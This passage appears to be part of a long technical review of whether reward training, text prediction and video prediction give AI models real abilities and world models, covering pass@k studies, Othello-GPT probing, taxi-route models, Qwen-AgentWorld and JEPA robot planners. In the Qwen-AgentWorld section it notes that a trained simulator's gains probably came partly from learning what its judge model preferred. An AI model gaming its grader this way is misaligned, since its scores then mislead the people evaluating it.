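Yue and colleagues compared models trained with rewards to their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were far better on a single attempt and still ahead with a few, but the base models overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts, solving more of the problems overall. The trained models' solutions were also ones that the base models were already fairly likely to produce. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods made models better at finding solutions they could already produce,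 but did not extend the range of problems they could solve. Copying solutions from a stronger model could extend that range.

If they are right in general, that supports Pachocki's description of reward training as "unlocking" what a model learned in pretraining. But large values of *k* are a dubious test when answers are short. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues knew of this problem, so they read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest questions and found that many contained correct reasoning. Guessing also can't explain their results on programming problems, where the programs had to pass tests. In a later study, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if another model judged its reasoning sound too. By that measure, the trained model they examined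 stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME even with many attempts.

The other objection is that the training had been too short and too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tried longer training in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep it from settling too early on a few solutions, they penalised it for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, which they periodically replaced with a newer one. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well, extra training added little to pass@k and sometimes lowered it, as Yue and colleagues had found.

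ProRL shows that reward training can extend a model's abilities, at least for a small model on unfamiliar puzzles. However, its starting model had already learned from the written solutions of a much larger reasoning model, so it may already have had useful skills that it had never combined.

Reward training seems to be best at teaching models to combine skills they already have. Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using made-up operations on strings of letters. They first taught a model each operation separately, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model could then handle longer chains than any it had practised. Training it on worked examples of the same two-step problems didn't have this effect. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang and colleagues reported a compatible result, using models whose pretraining data they fully controlled.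 Reward training produced real gains on problems slightly beyond what a model could already do, but it helped models apply their skills in a new setting only if pretraining had included at least a little data from that setting.

Many experiments on this question use small models because university researchers can't afford large ones. Outsiders also can't run the pass@k test on the base models behind GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2, so the evidence from 2026 is less direct. Ivanov found that models kept gaining ability at a fixed loss well after the first reasoning models, which would be surprising if reward training only brought out a small amount of ability the models already had. According to 机器之心, Anthropic now trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, a far broader range than in any of the 2025 studies.

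On long tasks, it also becomes harder to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable old one. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps in a row. If a base model gets each step right 10% of the time, it completes the proof once in 10^20 attempts. If reward training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the proof 12% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, and pass@k with an astronomically large *k* would credit it with the whole proof. In practice, only the trained model can prove the theorem. The labs' recent results in mathematics may well have come from making many individually familiar steps reliable.

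### The cake after ten years

LeCun called reinforcement learning the cherry on the cake because of how little feedback it provides. On slides from the time, he estimated a few bits for some attempts in reinforcement learning and millions of bits per sample for prediction. This is still roughly right as a description of feedback. A model that writes 10,000 tokens and then learns only whether its answer was correct gets at most one bit of information from them, while in pretraining it would get a correction at every token. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that reinforcement learning worked as well when they trained a tiny add-on to a model as when they adjusted all of its parameters, as one would expect if reinforcement learning gave the model little information to store.

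But the amount of feedback turned out to be a poor guide to its effect. The few bits that separate o3 from GPT-4o added 22 points, well over a year of progress at the leading companies' usual pace. Similarly, a knowledgeable person who never checks their work can improve a lot from one short piece of advice if they always follow it. The computing power used for reinforcement learning has also grown. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI reported using about as much of it on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining.

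This weakens LeCun's claim that predictive learning was the bottleneck, at least for text in the years after GPT-4, because OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 with almost no improvement in prediction. It doesn't weaken his claim that general AI needs predictive learning, because all of these models had a great deal of it before reward training began. No one can assign each stage a percentage of the credit, because the two combine more like factors in a product than terms in a sum. Reward training has nothing to work on without pretraining, and a base model without reward training is poor at math.

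It is still unclear how much a better base model adds when the reward training is the same. Anthropic put Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 through later training in the same batch. Their losses were 0.243 and 0.237, and their scores were 177.4 and 179.4, according to 机器之心. The model with the lower loss scored two points higher, as Pachocki would expect, but the difference is too small to tell much from. A much better experiment would be to give the base model behind GPT-4o the reward training that OpenAI uses now and compare it with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the old model came close, most of the progress since 2024 would be due to reward training.

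## Experiments on whether text predictors learn how the world works

A model can reach a low prediction loss either by recovering the process that produced its data or by collecting many rules of thumb. Suppose a model trains on logs of a lift in a five-storey building, which record only "up", "down" and "stay". It could work out the lift's floor by counting the ups and downs, or it could learn that a long run of "up" usually ends in "down". Both methods predict ordinary logs well, but if a child sends the lift up and down for an hour, only counting still shows when it has reached the top.

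If models mostly learn rules of thumb, lowering their loss may not make them much better in unfamiliar situations, which would support LeCun against Pachocki. Researchers have mostly tested whether models learn more than rules of thumb by using small models and artificial data, because then they know exactly what process produced the data.

### Probing and behavioural tests

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. In probing, a researcher records the activations for many lift logs along with the floor for each, then trains a small separate program, the probe, to work out the floor from the activations alone. If the probe gives the right floor for new logs, the activations contain the floor in some form. The probe might be doing the counting itself, so researchers also probe an untrained network for comparison.

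Even then, the model may not use the information. To find out, researchers change the activations until the probe reads "fifth floor" instead of "third" and then check whether the model stops predicting "up".

Behavioural tests ignore the activations and put the model in situations that its training data didn't cover. A model can make mostly legal predictions without having learned the rules, so these tests need to do more than count them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the players continue until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. The paper therefore compares the longer continuations that a model accepts. For example, a model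 trained on logs of a lift's movements should accept exactly the same future movements after two logs that end on the same floor, but not after two that end on different floors.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, a player must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. So whether a move is legal depends on the colours of many discs, and these change every turn. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares such as "C5, D6", not the board or the rules.

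Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, gave an illegal move as its top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because the rate rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

A probe classified each square as empty, black or white from the model's activations, and was wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the activations so that the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The intervention worked equally well for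 boards that no legal game can produce, and that therefore could not have appeared in the training games. This is hard to explain unless the network had a working model of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model stored the Othello board more simply than it first seemed. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, had told black discs from white with only about 75% accuracy. It reached 99.6% when trained instead to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Storing the board this way makes sense because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Adding one list of numbers to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner in the stored board.

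The experiments also revealed shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the model often arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be read. At that stage of the game, most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so simpler rules may be enough to predict the legal moves. Even late in the game, though, changing the stored board still changed the predicted moves. Even this small network therefore seems to have learned both a model of the board and some rules of thumb.

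### Directions without a map

Vafa and colleagues trained models on routes through Manhattan, with start and end points taken from real taxi rides. Each training example gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. One training set used the shortest routes, another used the shortest routes after random changes to the length of each street to imitate traffic, and the third used random routes. The model trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

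In the table below, the "same-place score" is how often the model allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. In the detour tests, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, and the model had to reach the destination from there.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Same-place score | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% | Detour at 50% |
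|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | Almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | Almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens. With detours at 1% of turns, at most about a third of routes that long would include one, and 31% of the routes failed. A single detour must therefore usually have been enough to make a route fail.

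Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the random-route model's directions. Their map had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. When they added mistakes to correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes can't explain the distortions in the model's map.

This is less damning than it looks. The model with the strange map still completed 97% of its routes when half its turns could be replaced. The same-place score is also very strict, because it counts a failure if even one continuation gets more than 1% probability after one route but not after the other.

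The training data made the biggest difference. Shortest routes never include a recovery from a wrong turn, while random routes include each street in many contexts. The random set was also far larger, but size alone doesn't explain the gap. The traffic set had about 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest routes, and the model trained on it did no better. Similarly, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the new tests, while a version trained on about 110,000 championship games failed them. This agrees with Suwandi's bound, under which a plan is safe only if it stays within situations the data covered well.

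### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that could predict orbits had also learned Newton's law. Under that law, the force between two bodies is proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

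Researchers trained a model of 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law of gravitation every time.

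*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to how the data was encoded. The original model split each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, with nothing to indicate that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. Even after training, the token representations captured position poorly (a linear probe could recover the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86), which would make it very hard for the model to calculate a force that depends on distance.

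Liu and colleagues gave their own model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to past positions during training so that it learned to recover from small errors. What it learned then depended on how many past positions it could see. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration that gravity causes. A model that sees only the last two positions therefore needs the acceleration, and a probe could read the force from such a model with an R² of about 0.999. A model that saw 100 positions encoded the size and shape of the ellipse instead, with an R² of about 0.998, and made more accurate predictions.

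The model with the longer context learned Kepler's solution, which is correct for this data. The original simulations left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and nothing in the data favored a model that used forces. Physicists prefer Newton's law largely because it also explains tides and falling apples, which were not in either model's training data. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so it isn't clear whether even their Newtonian model could apply forces to a new task.

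Vafa and colleagues found that this can be a real gap. They gave models 100 examples from Othello in which each board had an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and checked whether the models gave the same label to different move orders that lead to the same board. A network that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 out of a perfect 1, and one starting from scratch scored 0.71. The trained network's activations may well have contained the board, as in the earlier probing experiments, but that didn't help it learn something new about boards from 100 examples.

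### Probing larger language models

Some of the Othello results carry over to bigger networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) taught the game to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board's layout from the models with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards, and found that the models had learned similar features.

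Training on ordinary text also gives models internal structure they can use. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that linear probes could read the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from Llama 2's activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic went further and changed activations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model had stored Dallas's state and Texas's capital as separate facts and combined them, as one would hope a model of the world would do.

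The same study also found the model using a patchwork of methods. To add 36 and 59, it used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. People aren't usually taught to add this way, but the method gives the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues said their technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples may not be typical.

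Language models of that period did worse on behavioural tests. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats, and it solved every one that had a single solution. They then compared sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. For instance, "Ann is in seat 1 and Ben is in seat 3" is equivalent to "Ann is in seat 1 and Cy is in seat 2". Equivalent clues allow the same further statements, but GPT-4 treated them that way only 21% of the time. GPT-4 predates reasoning models, so this result may not apply to them.

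### Language models as simulators

More recent evidence comes from language models that simulate the software AI agents use. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one such model, released in June 2026 by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The model reads a description of a computer system, the history so far and an agent's next action, then predicts the text the system would return. It covers seven settings, including command lines, web search, software projects and phone screens converted to text.

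Predicting a program's output can take several steps of reasoning about cause and effect. In one example, an agent requests data from a web server on the same machine and passes the reply to a program that formats it. The server software was never installed, so the server never started and the request fails without a message. The formatting program then gets empty input and prints a particular error, which the model predicted.

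The Qwen Team tested such predictions on 2,170 cases taken from its records of what real systems had returned to leading agents. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real output for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. File contents had to match exactly, while details such as timestamps only had to be plausible. On a scale of 0 to 100, the largest Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.71, GPT-5.4 got 58.25 and Claude Opus 4.6 got 57.80. The model that Qwen-AgentWorld was built from got 54.74.

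Qwen-AgentWorld's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 means little, especially since it was trained on rewards from a judge that used the same five criteria. But general-purpose models did almost as well as this specialist, so they had evidently learned a good deal about how computers respond to actions. Every model did worst at search, where the best score was 37.82, because models can't predict the contents of web pages they haven't seen.

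The Qwen Team also rewarded a model for predicting only command-line output, and its scores rose in three other settings, including search. The team thinks the model learned general knowledge of how environments behave. But some of the improvement probably came from learning what kind of answer the judge preferred, since the gains appeared within ten training steps and command lines contain few facts about the web.

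The simulator helped to train better agents, though not in every case. These are results for agents with 35 billion parameters:

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in 4,000 simulated computer workspaces | QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| Practice with simulated tools | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| The same, with detailed instructions for the simulator | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 36.1 |
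| Practice at searching fictional worlds | WideSearch | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Predicting what systems return, with no practice as an agent | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |

Simulated tools didn't help until the simulator had instructions specifying details such as what the hidden databases contained and which errors to introduce. Without those instructions, it had to make up these details, as a person would if asked to list the files on a stranger's computer.

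For the search training, the simulator generated consistent fictional worlds, such as one set in 2030, where 430 people had moved to Mars. Agents trained in these worlds scored 50.3 on real searches, while agents trained on a live search engine scored 45.6. The simulated training worked better because the simulator was instructed to keep full answers out of its search summaries, so the agents learned to open the pages and read them.

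The last row bears most directly on LeCun's view that agents must predict the results of their actions, and that almost no agents built on language models can. In that experiment, a language model practised only such predictions and then did better as an agent on all seven benchmarks the team tried. When it predicted results while reasoning through command-line tasks, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before the training. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages. The untrained model wrongly predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before looking at the route, and it fixed the list of recipients instead.

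This result supports LeCun's principle but counts against his description of language models, at least in software environments. The experiment would be more convincing if it included a comparison model given the same amount of reward training on a different task, because extra practice at reasoning might also have helped.

### An argument for world models beyond language

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues argue in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) that language models have the wrong training objective. Text is only a partial record of the world, and many different situations can produce the same sentence. Training a model to predict the sentence does not directly reward it for inferring which situation produced it or for tracking how that situation changes. They propose a design much like LeCun's, in which language and vision models would estimate the world's present state.

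Othello-GPT learned to track the board because that was the best way to predict moves, even though its objective, like a language model's, didn't require a consistent model of the world. Alaswad and colleagues accept that language models learn some structure like this but argue that it is fragile. They make a stronger point when they list things that text rarely records, such as exact speeds and forces, or several events happening at once. Those omissions are a reason to expect particular gaps in what a model learns from text, whatever its design.

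The experiment used a new game, FLUX, which begins with a row of five numbers (2, 1, 3, 1, 2). Players take turns doubling a number or halving it, rounding down, and any number that reaches zero disappears. One player, the Shrinker, wins by reducing the row to a single number, and the other, the Amplifier, wins by pushing the total above 20. If neither has won by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and the Amplifier wins otherwise.

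A language model turned the written rules into an exact simulator, and a simple reinforcement learning program played 30,000 practice games in it. That program then played against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It won 79% of the games and they won 11%. In the remaining 10%, the language models made invalid moves.

The comparison was very uneven because the winner had practised 30,000 times, while the language models had only read the rules. The language models also saw the current row at every turn, so they hardly needed to remember anything, and the result is little evidence of whether they could keep track of a hidden situation. The winner wasn't a strong planner either. As the Shrinker, it lost every game against a hand-written rule that looked one move ahead.

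The three language models played poorly. As the Amplifier, they won 10% to 16% of their games, while random play would have won about 10%. But these models were old by May 2026. GPT-6 Astra has since done far better on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

Alaswad and colleagues call the experiment a case study and don't claim that it proves their general argument. In one respect it counts against that argument, because a language model wrote the simulator. An agent that can write and run code could write a simulator in the middle of a game and use it to plan. It would then have an explicit world model built from what it learned by predicting text.

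### From toy models to frontier systems

Othello-GPT is small, but one example is enough to show that learning to predict sequences can produce an internal model that a network uses. The taxi models similarly show that almost perfect predictions don't guarantee a coherent internal model. To find out how often the largest language models succeed or fail in these ways, researchers have to test those models directly.

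There are reasons to expect large models to do better. The taxi models' training data described Manhattan only through lists of directions. A frontier model's training data also includes guidebooks, addresses, news reports and complaints about one-way streets. Because the same fact about the city can help predict all of these, storing it once in a form that works everywhere is more useful than storing a rule of thumb that works for only one kind of list.

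But success is also harder to interpret in a large model. If GPT-6.2 Astra gives the right force on a planet, it may be using the formula from a textbook. That knowledge is useful, but it doesn't show that the model could have discovered the law from orbits, as Newton did. A fair test of discovery needs a process that the model's training data doesn't describe.

The lesson about varied data probably applies at any size. Text about software is full of failed commands, error messages and repairs, so a model can learn what happens after a mistake. People write much less about physical slips and how they recover from them. This difference would produce agents that are good at programming and poor at housework, as LeCun complains, even if nothing deeper prevented language models from learning about the physical world.

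Researchers can also run some of these tests on frontier systems. Probing requires access to activations, which outsiders don't have for the best commercial models, but the same-place test requires only a model's answers. A researcher could give an agent the same edits to a large spreadsheet in two different orders that end in the same result, then ask it identical questions about the sheet. If the agent is keeping track of the sheet, its answers should match.

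## Experiments on learning to predict from video and robot data

Video records much that people rarely write down, such as how a glass slides when someone bumps the table and how someone catches it. If LeCun is right that text leaves this knowledge out, a machine that learned to predict video should handle physical tasks better than one trained only on text. Researchers have tested this idea on simulated blocks, real robot arms and computer-generated worlds. Any such machine first has to deal with the huge number of ways a video can continue.

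### The blurred average

Simple arithmetic explains the blurry video predictions that LeCun described in 2017. Suppose a pencil is balanced on its tip and is equally likely to fall left or right, and a model has to predict a picture with only two pixels. The left pixel is 1 if the pencil falls left and 0 otherwise, and the right pixel is the other way round. If the model predicts the values *a* and *b*, and training penalises the squared error, the expected penalty is

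$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-a)^2 + b^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a^2 + (1-b)^2\right]$$

A model that always predicts left (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) has a loss of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. A model that predicts 1/2 for both pixels has a loss of 1/2 every time. Training therefore favours a grey blur across both pixels, even though that outcome never happens.

Predicting the average of the possible outcomes gives the lowest error for pictures of any size. A video model can't avoid this by giving every possible picture its own probability, as language models do with their 100,000 or so tokens, because even a black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels can take 2^4096 forms, or about 10^1,233.

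### Drawing one future or predicting a summary

Generative video models avoid the blur by picking one possible future at random and drawing it in full. Some draw it piece by piece, as a language model writes a sentence. Many others are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps. The early steps determine roughly where things are, including which way the pencil falls, and the later ones fill in the detail. Starting from different noise can make the pencil fall a different way, but each video is sharp. OpenAI's Sora is a diffusion model, and Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that its release started a debate about whether such a system counts as a world model.

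Generating every detail of the next picture takes a lot of computation, and most of that detail is useless to an agent. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, predicts a summary of the picture instead. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field, where the model should predict the path of a moving object but not the exact position of each blade of grass.

A JEPA for planning has two main parts, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe in a particularly simple form. An encoder turns each picture $o_t$ into a summary $z_t$, which in their model is a list of 192 numbers. A predictor takes that summary and an action $a_t$, and predicts the next summary. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted summary and the one that the encoder gives for the real next picture:

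$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = \text{pred}(z_t, a_t), \qquad L_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Training never turns a summary back into a picture, so the encoder can leave things out. If the summary of the pencil records only that it has fallen, the predictor can be exactly right.

This works for details that don't matter. If the summary does record the direction, the predictor again faces two possible outcomes and does best by predicting their average. If the uncertain event is whether a pedestrian will step into the road, a predictor that gives a single answer must either average the two futures or rely on an encoder that ignores the pedestrian, and both are bad. LeCun's 2022 design had an extra input that could represent the different outcomes. LeWorldModel has no such input, which does little harm in its tests because the simulated physics is predictable, but would do more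 harm in traffic.

### Collapse and SIGReg

A JEPA can also reach zero loss without learning anything, a failure researchers call collapse. This happens if the encoder gives every picture the same summary, say 192 zeros, and the predictor always outputs that summary.

V-JEPA 2 avoids it with an older trick. The target summaries come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, and training can't adjust the copy directly to make the targets easier to predict. This works in practice, though nobody fully understands why. LeWorldModel instead adds a penalty called SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025:

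$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Here *Z* is a batch of summaries and λ, usually 0.1, sets the weight of the penalty. The program calculates it as follows:

1. It treats each summary in the batch as a point in a space of 192 dimensions.
2. It picks a random direction in that space and records how far along it each point lies, which gives one number per picture.
3. It measures how much the spread of those numbers differs from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
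4. It repeats this for 1,024 random directions and averages the results.

If the encoder collapses, it puts all the points in the same place, so their distribution in every direction is a spike instead of a bell curve, and the penalty is large. An encoder that used only a few of its 192 numbers would also be penalized, because a flat cloud of points doesn't form a standard bell curve in every direction. A theorem from 1936 guarantees that if the points form a standard bell curve in every direction, the whole cloud is a round Gaussian.

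Earlier penalties were easier to satisfy. VICReg, the best known, checks only that each number in the summary varies enough and that different numbers aren't correlated. A summary consisting of a single number that was always +1 or −1 would satisfy VICReg, although it could distinguish only two kinds of picture. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) proves a more general version of this. VICReg raises an upper limit on how much information the summaries carry, but the limit can rise without the information increasing. SIGReg closes the gap between the limit and the actual information if it fully succeeds. The paper is purely theoretical, but the practical benefit is clear from LeWorldModel, whose closest predecessor needed a loss with seven terms.

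### A robot arm that learned mostly from internet video

V-JEPA 2 is the largest published test of LeCun's idea that a machine can learn mostly by watching. Researchers at Meta trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the model to predict summaries of the hidden parts. This stage used no action data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm controlled remotely by people, including failed attempts.

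An operator gives the system a picture of the goal. The program tries hundreds of possible movements in the predictor, keeps those whose predicted summaries are closest to the summary of the goal picture, and refines them over several rounds. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the program plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, and ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, which had learned to imitate human operators from over a million recorded robot movements, and with Cosmos, a generative video model from Nvidia that they adapted to the same robot data.

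| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | not tested | 60% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | not tested | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
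| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

The comparison with Cosmos is the closest thing here to a direct test of predicting summaries against predicting pixels. Cosmos had learned from 20 million hours of video, far more than V-JEPA 2, but it took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and it never placed an object successfully. This favours LeCun's design, with some reservations. Nvidia had not built Cosmos to control robots, and because it was so slow, the researchers let it consider only a tenth as many movements. Each figure is based on only ten or twenty trials, so small differences could be due to chance. Oddly, the arm also succeeded more often at placing boxes than at grasping them, which suggests that the set-ups differed in difficulty.

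The robot also had a good deal of help from people. For the pick-and-place tasks, it received three pictures in turn, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. So a person had already worked out that the arm must grasp the object before moving it. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

They did not test a robot built on a language model, which would have been a better test of LeCun's wider claim. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described such a system, π0.5. It starts from a model trained on web text and images, then learns to imitate people operating robots. It tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it made many mistakes. This counts against the strongest version of LeCun's view. But π0.5 also needed hundreds of hours of demonstrations in homes,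 plus data from other robots, so it isn't evidence that text and pictures are enough.

### LeWorldModel and small changes to the scene

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters. It trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours and plans in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM, which uses an encoder pretrained on 142 million images. Its best-known test is Push-T, a simulated game in which a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a given position.

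Maes and colleagues used linear probes to recover the block's position from the model's summaries almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99 with the true value) and the block's angle fairly well (0.90). So the model had learned where things were from prediction alone, much as Othello-GPT learned the state of the board from predicting moves.

In May 2026 many of the same researchers published a set of standard tests in *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). Tech Times summarised the finding as "current models stay brittle" (*Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). Under familiar conditions, LeWorldModel solved 94% of Push-T problems and 72% of problems that involved moving a cube with a simulated arm. A program that imitated expert movements, with no world model, solved 84% of the cube problems.

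The researchers then changed how Push-T looked in separate tests, where success rates were lower from the start. PLDM in this table is the predecessor whose loss has seven terms.

| Change to the scene | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
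| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

A success rate of 6% with a different background is a striking failure, because the background has no effect on how a block slides. But LeWorldModel and PLDM were trained on only one colour scheme, so they were unlikely to have learned to ignore colour. DINO-WM's success rate fell only slightly when the pusher or the block changed colour, probably because its encoder was trained on millions of varied pictures, although the rate was already too low to fall far. V-JEPA 2, which was trained on a million hours of video, worked in unfamiliar laboratories. Varied training data may therefore fix much of this weakness, as random routes did for the taxi models.

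The paper also reports that, across four levels of difficulty, the model's prediction errors were about as large when its plans succeeded as when they failed. This result fits less well with the idea that better prediction is what matters. OpenAI can track its language models with a single loss, but a low prediction error in a JEPA is little indication that a plan will work. An error in the block's position can ruin a plan, while an equally large error elsewhere in the summary may not matter.

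### Learning while planning

NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) notes that even after millions of practice steps, a robot can still encounter something new, such as a change in lighting or an object that weighs less than expected. A person who picks up an unexpectedly light suitcase adjusts within a second. Most world models can't adjust this way because their parameters stay fixed after training.

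*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) lets the model keep learning during the task. The model plans, acts, and compares the summary it predicted with the summary of the picture it then sees. It uses the last five comparisons to make one small correction to a few of its parameters, then plans again. This needs no labels or rewards, and it added at most 0.03 seconds per plan in the paper's timing tests.

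Adapting helped most where the model had little relevant training. A model trained on 1,000 recorded examples of pushing one shape succeeded 28.1% of the time with fixed parameters and 60.8% when it adapted. A fixed model trained on 16 times as many examples reached only 43.5%. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, adapting raised the success rate from 53.3% to 66.0%, and to 78.7% when the program corrected a different layer. Adapting made almost no difference where the fixed model already did well. It also helped only modestly when the block or its target turned red, probably because the model used colour to tell the two apart.

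All of this happened in simulation, and AdaJEPA isn't yet continual learning because, as *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) points out, it resets to its original parameters at the start of every attempt. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) describes a version that keeps its corrections from one attempt to the next. *LeMémoire* (2026) leaves the parameters unchanged. Its model stores the effects of its recent actions, infers from them how slippery or heavy things are, and uses that in its predictions. When the physics went beyond the training range or changed in several ways at once, this worked better than correcting the parameters.

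### When a JEPA recovers the true state of the world

A model that hasn't collapsed could still store the world in a scrambled form. When a camera films a robot arm with two joints, for example, each picture has thousands of pixels, but two numbers, the joint angles, determine all of them. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) ask when training recovers those numbers. They study a JEPA with no predictor. Training makes its summaries of two nearby moments as similar as possible, while SIGReg keeps the summaries spread out in a round Gaussian cloud.

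Their main theorem assumes that the underlying numbers are independent of one another, that each follows a bell curve, and that from one moment to the next each moves slightly towards its average and picks up some random noise:

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

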